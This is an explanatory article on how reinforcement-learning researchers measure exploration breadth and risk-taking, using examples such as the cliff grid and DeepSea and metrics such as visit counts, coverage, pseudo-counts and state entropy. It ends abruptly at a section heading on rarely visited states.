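# Measuring exploration breadth and risk-taking in reinforcement learning agents

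## What are exploration and risk in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes an action in an environment, which returns a new situation and a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward. Nobody gives the agent a list of correct actions, so it can learn only from the actions it has tried and the situations it has reached.

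Exploration means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Wide exploration can find good options that a narrow search would miss, but it can also end badly, as when a robot falls down the stairs or a trading program loses money. Risk is the possibility of such outcomes. An agent can take risks while it learns, and it may also keep behaving in a risky way afterward because doing so yields more reward on average. Exploration and risk are therefore separate quantities, although a single action, such as a step toward an unfamiliar edge, can add to both.

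### The cliff grid

We can introduce the vocabulary with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start (S) and the goal (G) are in the bottom corners, with ten cliff cells (C) between them.

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
S C C C C C C C C C C G
```

The state is the part of the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's cell. The agent can act from 37 states, made up of three full rows of twelve cells plus the start, according to the *Cliff Walking* documentation in Gymnasium, a software library of test environments. The actions are moves up, down, left and right, and every move brings a reward of −1. An episode is one run from the start to the end.

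A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. The whole set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule p(s′, r | s, a) for the probability of each next state and reward. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. On the grid, how the agent reached a cell does not affect what it can do from there.

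The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Three routes to the goal matter most:

| Route | Moves | Return | Return with γ = 0.9 | Moves from cells directly above the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | −7.46 | 10 |
| One row higher | 15 | −15 | −7.94 | 0 |
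| Top row | 17 | −17 | −8.33 | 0 |

Discounting reduces the penalty for the 15-move detour from 2 to about 0.5, so γ affects how large the penalty for caution appears. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three readings of γ. The agent may give more weight to immediate reward. There may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the task ends or changes at each step. Or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy, which Jensen thinks fits best with the usual practice of testing trained agents without a discount.

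So far, nothing in the grid is random. An agent that never steps down from the edge never falls, so the 13-move route is the best. In a slippery version, each of the ten moves from a cell directly above the cliff causes a fall with probability p, and a fall carries a penalty of F and ends the episode. An agent on the edge route reaches the goal with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 90% for p = 0.01 and about 60% for p = 0.05. The 15-move route carries no risk of a fall. Risk appetite is how much spread in outcomes an agent accepts for a given average when it knows the odds. Researchers measure it in several ways, some based only on the worst outcomes.

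Published versions of the grid have different rules and rewards, so a fall rate from one version means little in another. In Gymnasium, a fall gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start, but the episode continues. In Jensen's version, the episode ends at the cliff, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Gymnasium also has a slippery mode. According to EnvPool's *toy text*, the documentation of another library with the same grid, the agent then moves in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, with equal probability for all three. In this mode, an attempt to move right along the edge ends in the cliff one time in three, and the chance of making ten such moves without a fall is below 2%.

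### Exploration and exploitation

Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The greedy action is the one with the highest estimate. Taking it is called exploitation because the agent uses what it has already learned. An agent that always exploits can keep choosing a worse action, because it never corrects a low estimate for an action it never tries.

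The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the greedy one. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action with probability 92.5% and each of the others with probability 2.5%. A common alternative, softmax, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). If two actions have estimated values of −13 and −15, the better one is about 7.4 times as likely at β = 1 and about 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.1.

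On the cliff grid, this noise alone can cause falls, even when the ground is not slippery. An ε-greedy agent on the edge accidentally steps down 2.5% of the time, so over ten moves above the cliff it has a 22% chance of falling at least once. The top row is safer because a fall from there takes three random steps down instead of one.

Whether random exploration helps an agent depends on what there is to discover and how harmful mistakes are. Jensen ran agents with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, using Q-learning, a standard rule for updating the estimates. On the cliff grid, agents that took more random actions earned less reward, because there is only one goal to find and random steps lead off the edge. On a grid with no cliff and two goals, worth 20 and 50, some randomness could raise the chance that the agent found the better goal instead of settling for the nearer one. That benefit was less robust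 at lower learning rates, where all the agents explored more anyway.

Both ε-greedy and softmax explore randomly, by making the agent's choices noisier. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this dithering. They argue that it ignores how uncertain each estimate is, and so wastes effort on actions the agent already has good reason to rule out. For example, an agent with ε fixed at 0.1 still steps off the cliff 2.5% of the time after falling ten thousand times, even though it has nothing left to learn from falling.

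In directed exploration, the agent instead seeks information by trying actions whose results are uncertain given its data. Designers can encourage this with an exploration bonus, which is extra reward during training for states with low visit counts, or with starting estimates so high that every untried action looks attractive. Osband and colleagues also distinguish myopic exploration, which accounts only for the information the next action will bring, from deep exploration, which also accounts for what the agent could learn later from the state it reaches. An agent using deep exploration can therefore accept a series of small losses to reach an informative state.

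### DeepSea

DeepSea tests this ability. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an L-by-L grid and drops one row at every step, moving either left or right. Each right move carries a penalty of 0.01/L, and left moves carry none. The agent receives a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time, which gives a return of 0.99. Every other policy has a return of zero or slightly less.

The difficulty grows very quickly with size. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent choosing at random reaches the reward with probability 2 to the power −L, or about one episode in a thousand for L = 10 and one in a million for L = 20. Learning from the small costs lowers the chance further, because they steer the agent away from the reward. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has learned those costs in every cell along the diagonal but has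 never seen the reward. It goes right with probability 0.05 at each step, so for L = 10 its chance of success falls to about one in ten trillion.

Directed methods do far better. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes DeepSea as designed to be hard for ε-greedy agents but reliably solved by agents with count-based bonuses or optimistic starting estimates. In their 2019 test suite, Osband and colleagues compared three neural-network agents on grids of up to 50 by 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, scaled well to larger grids.

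A closely related idea is posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent randomly draws one set of value estimates from those that are plausible given its data, then acts greedily on that set until the episode ends. If the drawn estimates make the far corner look valuable, the agent keeps heading there. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025), which still uses DeepSea as a benchmark, attributes deep exploration to this persistence. It also notes a drawback in long episodes, where the agent cannot use new information until it draws again. Although the method is random, it counts as directed because the draws vary widely only where the agent has little data.

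In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) ran each method on this grid for 1,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. All the methods that added a bonus for uncertainty to their value estimates learned faster than posterior sampling.

DeepSea is a deliberately extreme case. It proves that random exploration can fail badly, but not that it usually does. The 2017 paper lists backgammon, Atari games and Go among the successes of agents with naive exploration, though it suggests that naive exploration may be why they needed so much data. One Go program trained on at least hundreds of billions of simulated games.

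### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Directed exploration needs some estimate of what the agent has yet to learn. This estimate can be wrong because epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can look alike in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more experience can remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment itself, so it remains however much the agent learns.

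The slippery grid has both kinds of uncertainty. An agent that has just arrived has epistemic uncertainty about p. If the true value is 0.05, a hundred moves above the cliff would let the agent estimate p to within about 0.02, and ten thousand moves to within about 0.002. Even an agent that knows p exactly has aleatoric uncertainty about whether its next trip along the edge will end in a fall, which happens 40% of the time.

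Measured as variance, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty add up to the total. Suppose the agent's data leave two values of p equally plausible, 0.02 and 0.08, and score a single move above the cliff as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The total variance of that score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The epistemic part is the variance between the two candidate values, 0.03² = 0.0009. The aleatoric part is the average variance within each of them, 0.0466. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore only about 2% of the total for one move. Over the whole edge route its share rises to about 16%, because the chance of reaching the goal is 82% if p is 0.02 and 43% if p is 0.08.

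Only the epistemic part is useful for exploration. Luis and colleagues warn that an estimate that combines the two parts may lead an agent to places where outcomes vary widely but there is little to learn. The cliff edge is such a place once the agent has a good estimate of p.

Their paper also shows that "risk" can mean different things. Their agent maximises its average value estimate plus λ times the epistemic standard deviation of that estimate, and they call it risk-seeking when λ is positive and risk-averse when λ is negative. Risk here is uncertainty from the agent's limited knowledge, whereas risk appetite in the cliff grid concerns gambles with known probabilities. An agent could favour actions whose values it is unsure of while avoiding every gamble with known probabilities.

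### Training data, single episodes and final policies

A claim that an agent "explores widely" or "takes risks" may refer to the data it gathered over all of training, its behaviour within one episode, or its final policy. These can differ sharply. For example, an ε-greedy agent may visit all 37 cells of the cliff grid during training, but a single trip along the edge passes through only 13 of them before the goal. Every run of the final policy also passes through only those 13 if the policy follows the edge and the agent no longer makes random moves.

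In DeepSea, an agent on an L by L grid visits exactly L cells per episode, one in each row, whatever it does. On a 10 by 10 grid, that is 10 of the 55 cells it can reach from the start. Breadth within an episode is therefore the same for every agent, and good explorers can be distinguished from bad ones only over many episodes. Even then, the cells an agent visited may not show why it went there. Osband and colleagues designed their test suite to measure only behaviour that is visible in the environment. This lets them compare very different agents, but one successful run to the corner looks the same whether it resulted from luck or a search for information.

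An agent can look risky or safe depending on what is measured. Jensen points out that researchers often train an agent with ε-greedy action selection and then test it with ε set to zero. On the ordinary cliff grid, an agent that has learned the edge route with ε = 0.1 falls on at least one trip in five while training continues, but never falls in the test. On the slippery grid with p = 0.05, the same policy falls on two trips in five, even with ε set to zero.

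## How are visited states counted?

The simplest record of exploration is the visit count N(s), the number of times an agent has been in state s. The number of unique states is the number of states with a count above zero. State coverage is the number of unique states divided by the number of states the agent could have reached. The cliff grid has 38 safe cells, which are the goal and the 37 cells from which the agent can act. An agent that has made only one trip along the edge has visited 14 of them, so its coverage is 37%.

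Even on this grid, researchers can choose different denominators. Gymnasium lists 48 observation values, one for each cell, including the cliff cells. Dividing by 48 gives 79% coverage for an agent that has visited every safe cell.

### Coverage over time

Coverage never falls, because a visited state stays visited. Researchers therefore plot it against the number of steps taken. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) defines cumulative coverage at training step t as

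C_t = |{ b(s_τ) : 0 ≤ τ ≤ t }|

where b assigns each state to one cell of a fixed grid and the bars give the number of distinct cells. Suppose an agent on the cliff grid takes the three routes to the goal one after another:

| Route just finished | Moves so far | Cells visited | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 14 | 37% |
| One row higher | 28 | 26 | 68% |
| Top row | 45 | 38 | 100% |

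An agent that takes only the edge route stays at 37% coverage however long it runs. An agent that takes the edge route thirty times before trying the other two still reaches 100%, after 422 moves. Its final coverage is the same as the quick agent's, but its average coverage over those 422 moves is 39%, compared with 95% for the quick agent. This average is the area under the coverage curve divided by the number of moves.

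Comparing two agents' coverage is fair only if both take the same number of steps, since extra steps can raise coverage but never lower it. An equal number of episodes is not enough, because episodes can differ in length.

Coverage is also hard to interpret without a random policy for comparison, because random moves eventually reach every state on an easy map. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that choose goals for an agent to explore, and every method reached full coverage on its grid worlds. Across nearly all the paper's environments, the typical area under the coverage curve was 0.860 for its own method, 0.787 and 0.742 for two rivals, and 0.402 for random actions. Both rivals therefore achieved more than 85% of the best score, and random actions achieved almost half of it without any learning.

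A random policy used as a baseline should differ from the agent only in how it picks actions. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained agents to search a video-game map for bugs. The agents often started episodes in rarely visited places, which would help even a random policy reach more of the map, so the researchers gave the random policy the same starting rule. It still reached only the easily accessible areas, while the trained agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. That percentage is based on an estimate that the map has about 25,000 reachable points.

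### Lifetime counts and episodic counts

A lifetime count accumulates over all of training, while an episodic count resets to zero at the start of each episode. If an agent takes the same route along the cliff edge once per episode for 100 episodes, each cell on the route ends with a lifetime count of 100, but its episodic count is only 1 at the end of each episode. If we look only at episodic counts, the agent appears never to revisit a cell.

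*METTA* (2026) therefore reports two figures for agents in a maze. The first is the share of open cells that an agent visits in an episode. The second is the overlap between consecutive episodes, which is the number of cells visited in both divided by the number visited in at least one, excluding the starting cell. Two trips along the cliff edge have an overlap of 1. If the second trip is one row higher, they share 3 of 25 cells, and the overlap is 0.12.

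The difference matters more when the agent earns a bonus for low counts. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018), a bonus based on lifetime counts fades toward zero as the agent revisits the same states. An alternative gives a fixed bonus the first time a state appears in each episode, so it does not fade over training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both types during training on game levels that change from one episode to the next. The lifetime bonus shrank greatly, while the episodic one rose for a time as the agent learned to collect it. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) summarises that study's wider finding that episodic bonuses tend to work better when episodes have little in common, and lifetime bonuses when episodes share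 much of their structure.

Both types remain in use. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), E3B, a current episodic bonus, approximates an episodic count of positions in simple navigation tasks without keeping an explicit tally.

### What counts as one state?

The definition of a state can change the count more than the agent's behaviour does. Suppose episodes on the cliff grid last up to 100 moves and the state includes the clock, as it should if the time left affects which action is best. The same cell at move 20 and at move 21 then counts as two states. A cell that lies d moves from the start contributes 101 − d states, so the 38 cells give 3,555 states in total. An agent that spends an episode pushing against the wall beside the start records 101 states without leaving the start cell.

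Researchers can also leave part of the state out of the count. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), the agent controls a ball in a maze, and the state is the ball's position and velocity. The coverage measure uses only position, so passing through a spot at different speeds counts as visiting the same state. The policy still receives the velocity, which it needs for steering.

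Counting visited states is also more complicated when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Kayal and colleagues worked with MiniGrid, a collection of small grid rooms, and counted both the positions an agent occupied and the distinct observations it received. In a large empty room, many positions look identical, so a count of observations misses much of the agent's movement. They reported position coverage as a percentage of all possible positions, but observation coverage as a percentage of the highest figure that any tested method achieved, so an observation coverage of 100% means only that no other method did better.

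### Counting in large spaces

In a continuous space, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every N(s) would be 0 or 1. Counting is useful there only with a rule for which states are similar enough to share a count.

The most direct rule divides each dimension into equal bins. Yang and colleagues used 50 per dimension, which gives 2,500 cells in two dimensions but about 39 trillion in eight. For their eight-dimensional task, they instead used an estimate based on distances between neighbouring points.

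Using fewer bins does not solve the problem. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, tested several measures on artificial data in 25 dimensions. They chose the number of bins so that evenly spread data would put about five points in each, then rounded up to a whole number per dimension. This rule gives two bins per dimension for any dataset from 6 points to about 168 million. That makes 33,554,432 bins in total, so a million points could fill at most 3% of them.

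Hollenstein and colleagues counted occupied bins and, whenever there were fewer points than bins, corrected the count by dividing it by the number of points. But with two bins per dimension, all the bins meet at the centre of the space, so a tiny cluster of points there can occupy as many bins as data spread over the whole space. They concluded that the bin count is not useful in high dimensions.

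Visits can be counted using a distance threshold instead of fixed bins. Gordillo and colleagues counted a position as new if it was more than 5 metres from every position already stored. Otherwise, the visit added one to the count of the nearest stored position. A smaller threshold would have meant storing more positions, while a larger one would have made new positions too rare for the agents to learn much from. For their bonus, Yang and colleagues counted the stored states within a fixed radius of each stored state, including the state itself. They first put all features on a common scale so that they could use one radius for all of them. Both rules use straight-line distance, so two points on opposite sides of a thin wall can share a count even if the walk between them is long.

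#### SimHash

In 2017, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, in *#Exploration*, replaced each state with a short binary code and counted the codes. Their method, SimHash, computes

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

where g(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and A is a matrix of random numbers with k rows. Each row defines a random plane through the origin, and the corresponding digit of the code records which side of the plane the state is on. States in similar directions from the origin therefore tend to receive the same code.

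A larger k separates states more finely. Two states separated by an angle of 10 degrees agree on any one digit with probability 1 − 10/180, or 94%. They share the whole code about 40% of the time if k is 16, but less than 3% if k is 64. No single value suits every task, and states with similar numbers can still be different situations. In images, a small key may matter more than a large patch of background. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to compress images before hashing them. Kayal and colleagues found that a bonus based on SimHash performed poorly on colour images in most of their environments, although exact counts gave the best results when the agent received a compact description of the grid.

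#### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a count from a density model, a program that learns how probable each state is from the states so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a state before a visit, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same state after learning from that visit. If these probabilities came from an ordinary tally, with N̂ visits to the state out of n̂ in total, they would satisfy

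ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, leaving two equations with two unknowns. The first gives N̂ = ρn̂. Substituting this into the second gives n̂(ρ′ − ρ) = 1 − ρ′, and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the model simply tallies visits and the state accounts for 3 of 10, then ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, and the formula returns 3. Pseudo-counts become useful when the model generalises. For example, if a new game frame resembles earlier ones and its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after one viewing, its pseudo-count is 1.94, although its true count was zero. A larger rise in probability would indicate a more novel frame and give a lower pseudo-count.

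The formula works only if another visit to a state never lowers the probability the density model gives it. Otherwise, the pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applied the method with a neural network for images, adds that the model's learning rate must decay. Otherwise, the count stops growing. For example, if a model moves each probability 1% of the way toward its latest observation, its pseudo-count can never exceed 99.

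Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts rose roughly in line with the true counts and ranked the two positions correctly. But they were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between the two positions was wrong. An agent can therefore use pseudo-counts to judge which of two states is more familiar, but a researcher should not report them as visit counts.

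An agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero. However, Kayal and colleagues cite a later comparison by Taiga and colleagues across Atari games, in which neither pseudo-counts nor three other exploration methods outperformed ε-greedy choice. Yang and colleagues consider counts ineffective for images under any approximation, because almost every image is effectively unique.

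### Bonuses for low counts

The usual count bonus adds β/√N(s) to the reward, where β sets the bonus's size. The bonus falls to half its initial value by the fourth visit and to a tenth by the hundredth. It uses a square root because the typical error of an average of N independent observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about the rewards and transitions it has sampled.

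An exploration bonus that shrinks faster than β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, can stop exploration too early. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Across the first 100 visits to a state, a bonus of β/√N totals 18.6β, while a bonus of β/N totals only 5.2β.

Either way, the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) attributes this instability to the changing counts. The same move earns a smaller reward each time, so the agent is always learning from partly outdated rewards.

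A bonus based on a count also makes that count a poor measure of success, because an agent that maximises it will tend to score well even when the count is badly chosen. On the cliff grid with a clock, a bonus for new states would, in the first episode, reward an agent that pushes against the wall as much as one that crosses unfamiliar ground. Hollenstein and colleagues raise the related problem that novelty measures are hard to use for comparing algorithms, because each algorithm optimises its own.

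Tang and colleagues trained their agents with the bonus but judged them on the task reward alone. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* measures coverage from the simulator's internal physical state, which neither the policy nor the bonus can use. Kayal and colleagues compared five measures: return, coverage of observations, coverage of positions, the randomness of the policy, and the time to find the reward. One method they tested, DIAYN, first trains an agent to behave in ways that are easy to tell apart, then trains it on the task. With compact observations, it had the highest coverage in most environments but generally the lowest return. Coverage alone would have made it look like the best method. Coverage also does not reflect how evenly visits are spread, which state entropy measures.

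### A coverage test on DeepSea

An agent must reach a state before it can receive a bonus there, so a bonus cannot directly encourage a first visit. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) tested how much this matters by removing all rewards from DeepSea and counting the cells that agents visited over 10,000 episodes. Agents can reach 1,275 cells on a 50 by 50 DeepSea grid.

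VBE adds an exploration bonus to the estimated value of an action instead of to the reward. It starts with one or more fixed random functions and trains a predictor to match each one. The bonus for an action is the largest prediction error. Since the predictors begin with random errors everywhere, even an action the agent has never tried can have a high bonus.

All the methods quickly reached about 300 cells. ACB and RND, which add bonuses to the reward, then largely stopped finding new ones, although RND's total kept rising slowly. DQN-P, which adds a fixed random function to its value estimates, also largely stopped. Bootstrapped DQN kept exploring but did not finish the grid, although it had covered the smaller 30-by-30 and 35-by-35 grids. Only VBE reached all 1,275 cells.

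The test did not include a random policy, but we calculate that an agent going left or right with equal probability would visit about 865 of the 1,275 cells (68%) in 10,000 episodes. An agent that stalls near 300 cells has therefore explored far less than a random one would. Consistent with this, Wahab and colleagues found that versions of ACB and RND that choose actions with some randomness covered much more of the grid, though still not all of it. The random agent's 68% overstates how well it explores, because the cells it misses are mostly far to the right and include the corner where DeepSea normally puts its reward.

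The ranking also depends on which policy the agents evaluate during training. In the main test, the agents learned the value of acting greedily without the bonus. When Wahab and colleagues included the bonus in the evaluated policy, ACB and RND outperformed VBE. The experiment therefore shows only that these bonuses can stop working early in one set-up.

### Estimating the number of unseen states

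DeepSea has a known number of states, but most environments do not. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A standard answer is the Chao1 estimate, which Anne Chao published in 1984:

Ŝ = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of states seen at least once, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If many states have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared at all, whereas if almost every state has appeared several times, the survey is probably close to complete. When visits are independent, the added term is in general a lower bound on the expected number of unseen states, and is exact when all states are equally likely.

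Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026), in *StateCraft*, applied the estimate to a program that clicks through a computer's file manager to collect training data. The program follows a fixed rule instead of learning, but the counting problem is the same. In 586,210 actions it reached 5,615 distinct states, of which 890 appeared once and 530 twice. The estimate is therefore

5,615 + 890² / (2 × 530) ≈ 6,362

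which means that the program had seen about 88.2% of the estimated total. Yet the same paper reports that the program visited only 9.6% of folders on average.

The two percentages have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all existing folders. Venturoli and colleagues ran 60 sessions, each with its own randomly generated set of folders and twenty runs of 300 actions, and averaged the share of folders visited. Coverage was 63% at the top level but about 1% seven levels down. The 88.2% is a share of the states that the program's way of clicking seems likely to reach, pooled over the whole training set. Folders that the program almost never reaches barely affect f₁ or f₂, so the estimate largely misses them.

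The cliff grid shows the same weakness in an extreme form. After a hundred trips along the edge, no cell has a count of 1, so nothing in the counts suggests that any cells are missing, even though the agent has never visited 24 of the 38. Venturoli and colleagues also warn that visits within a run depend on one another, which limits what the estimate can show, and that the estimate does not establish that the agent has visited every reachable state.

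## How evenly are the visits spread?

Suppose two agents have each visited all four states of an environment. The first spent 25% of its time in each state, while the second spent 97% in one state and 1% in each of the others. Both have 100% coverage, although the second hardly explored.

State entropy separates them. If d(s) is the share of its time that an agent spends in state s, then

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

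where the sum runs over all states. The even agent has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386, the maximum for four states, and the other has 0.168. The effective number of states, e^H, is easier to read. It is the number of equally visited states that would give the same entropy, and here it is 4 for the first agent and about 1.18 for the second.

On the cliff grid, the agent that takes each of the three routes once has an effective number of 34.4 out of 38. The one that takes the edge route thirty times before trying the other two has only 17.9.

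State entropy is different from policy entropy, which measures how random the agent's choice of action is. An agent can zigzag up and down the columns of the cliff grid and visit each of the 38 safe cells once in 37 moves. Its policy entropy is zero because it never chooses at random, yet its state entropy is the highest possible. An agent on a large open grid that picks all four moves with equal probability has the highest possible policy entropy, but it lingers near the start because its steps keep cancelling out. Many algorithms add a bonus for policy entropy during training. Yang and colleagues classify this method, along with ε-greedy action selection, as dithering.

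### Full coverage with uneven visits

SUN, a method from Yang and colleagues, repeatedly picks a goal that is both rarely visited and within reach. It scores each candidate goal g from the current state s as V(s, g)/n, where n is the number of times g has been visited and V(s, g) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach g. An unreachable goal therefore scores zero. With γ = 0.99, a goal visited half as often as another can be up to about 69 steps farther away and still score as high.

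The two rival methods in their comparison choose goals differently. AdaGoal picks the goal on which several value estimates disagree most, and DISCOVER adds this disagreement to the average estimate. Coverage of state-action pairs could not rank the methods on the three grid worlds, because its average over training was at least 0.992 for all of them. Entropy could. The table gives its average over training, as a fraction of the maximum:

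| Grid | SUN | AdaGoal | DISCOVER | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreeRoom | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| FourRoomStuck | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| GridMaze | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.910 |

Normalised entropies make the differences look small because entropy is a logarithm. In a space of 400 state-action pairs, a normalised entropy of 0.988 means an effective number of 372, and 0.910 means 233.

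The environment also limits how even the visits can be. ThreeRoom has three isolated rooms, and only 5% of episodes start in the third. Since all episodes have the same length, no policy can raise the effective number of rooms above 2.36. Random actions nearly match SUN there and outperform both competing methods.

In Pendulum, where the agent swings a weighted rod, random actions had the highest entropy of any method (0.947, against 0.934 for SUN) and the lowest coverage (0.739, against 0.827). SUN's entropy fell during training while its coverage rose, so a fall in entropy can accompany wider exploration. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent can reach rare positions only by building up momentum, which takes it through the common positions repeatedly.

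### Measuring spread in continuous spaces

Researchers can also compute entropy from bin counts, but in high dimensions this fails for much the same reason as coverage does. Yang and colleagues found that in an eight-dimensional lunar-landing task, almost every occupied bin held a single sample. The entropy was then just the logarithm of the number of occupied bins, so it gave no information beyond coverage.

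Bins also hide how points are spread inside them. In a demonstration by Yang and colleagues, two datasets filled the same nine bins equally, one with tight clusters and the other with wide ones. Both had a binned entropy of ln 9. The researchers then used an estimate that needs no bins:

Ĥ = ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln c + (m/n) Σ ln R(i)

Here n is the number of points, m the number of dimensions, R(i) the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, c the volume of a ball of radius 1, and ψ a standard function close to the logarithm. Larger gaps between neighbours give a higher entropy. The estimate was −10.65 for the tight clusters and −7.43 for the wide ones. Entropy can be negative in a continuous space, where e^H is an effective volume instead of a number of states. The wide clusters' effective volume was 25 times that of the tight ones.

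Simpler measures describe the shape of the whole cloud of visited points:

- **Bounding-box mean:** the average side length of the smallest box, aligned with the axes, that contains every point.
- **Nuclear norm:** the sum of the variances along all dimensions, which is the trace of the covariance matrix.
- **Radius of gyration:** the square root of the average squared distance from the points to their centre. This is the square root of the nuclear norm as defined here, so the two always rank datasets in the same order.

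The bounding box, variance and radius of gyration can all give a high score to an agent that leaves the middle of the space empty. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of length 1. If it spreads its visits evenly, the box has length 1, the variance is 0.083 and the radius of gyration is 0.29. If it spends half its time at each end and almost none in between, the box still has length 1, but the variance rises to 0.25 and the radius to 0.5, so by those two measures it explored more.

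#### Uniform relative entropy

Hollenstein and colleagues proposed comparing the agent's data directly with even coverage. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln [P(s)/Q(s)]

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum. If U is the uniform distribution and Q describes the agent's visits, uniform relative entropy is

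X = −KL(U‖Q) − KL(Q‖U)

The best possible score is zero. For the agent with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1%, KL(Q‖U) is 1.22, the gap between its entropy and the maximum, and KL(U‖Q) is 2.08. The score is the negative of their sum, −3.29. KL(U‖Q) grows without limit as any state's share approaches zero, so this measure penalises neglected states more than entropy does.

With continuous data, nobody knows Q exactly, so Hollenstein and colleagues tried two estimators. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) estimator finds the distance R from a point to its k-th neighbour and estimates the density there as k/(nVR^m), where n is the number of points, m is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In 25 dimensions, an error of 10% in R changes the estimated density by a factor of about 11. The estimate is also less accurate near the boundary, where part of the ball lies outside the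 space.

The nearest-neighbour-ratio (NNR) estimator mixes the agent's points with points drawn from the uniform distribution. It then counts how many of each point's neighbours come from each source and uses the ratio of these counts to estimate the ratio of the two densities. This avoids the boundary problem but limits how extreme the estimated ratio can be. The researchers added the KL divergences in both directions because both estimators give values that are too low when the first distribution is much more concentrated than the second.

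#### The test in 25 dimensions

Hollenstein and colleagues included all of these measures except the radius of gyration in the test that showed the weakness of bin counts. They used four kinds of artificial data and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Data | How coverage should change | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cloud growing from 1% to 150% of the space's width, with outside points moved to the boundary | Rise until 100%, then fall | Only the NNR version showed the fall |
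| One bell-shaped cluster widening from the centre | Rise toward even coverage | None of note for uniform relative entropy, which approached zero as it should |
| Two clusters widening | Rise toward even coverage | Bounding box soon reached its maximum; nuclear norm fell at one stage |
| Two clusters of fixed width moving apart | Rise, level off, then fall near the boundary | Bounding box and nuclear norm missed the empty space between them; NNR reached its limits |

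The growing cloud simulates an agent that overshoots and slides along the walls. At 150%, a third of the values in each dimension lie outside the space, so only about one point in 25,000 is inside it in every dimension. The rest are moved to the boundary, but the other measures did not detect this.

Hollenstein and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the fall in the nuclear norm, but the corridor example suggests one. Two tight clusters far from the centre can have a higher variance than evenly spread points, so widening the clusters can lower the score even as coverage improves.

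NNR was the better estimator for the growing cloud, while kNN appeared better for the clusters moving apart, so a researcher who reports uniform relative entropy also needs to name the estimator. The test used artificial data, so it shows how the measures respond to known shapes, but not which of them best predicts what a real agent will learn.

### Rarely visited states

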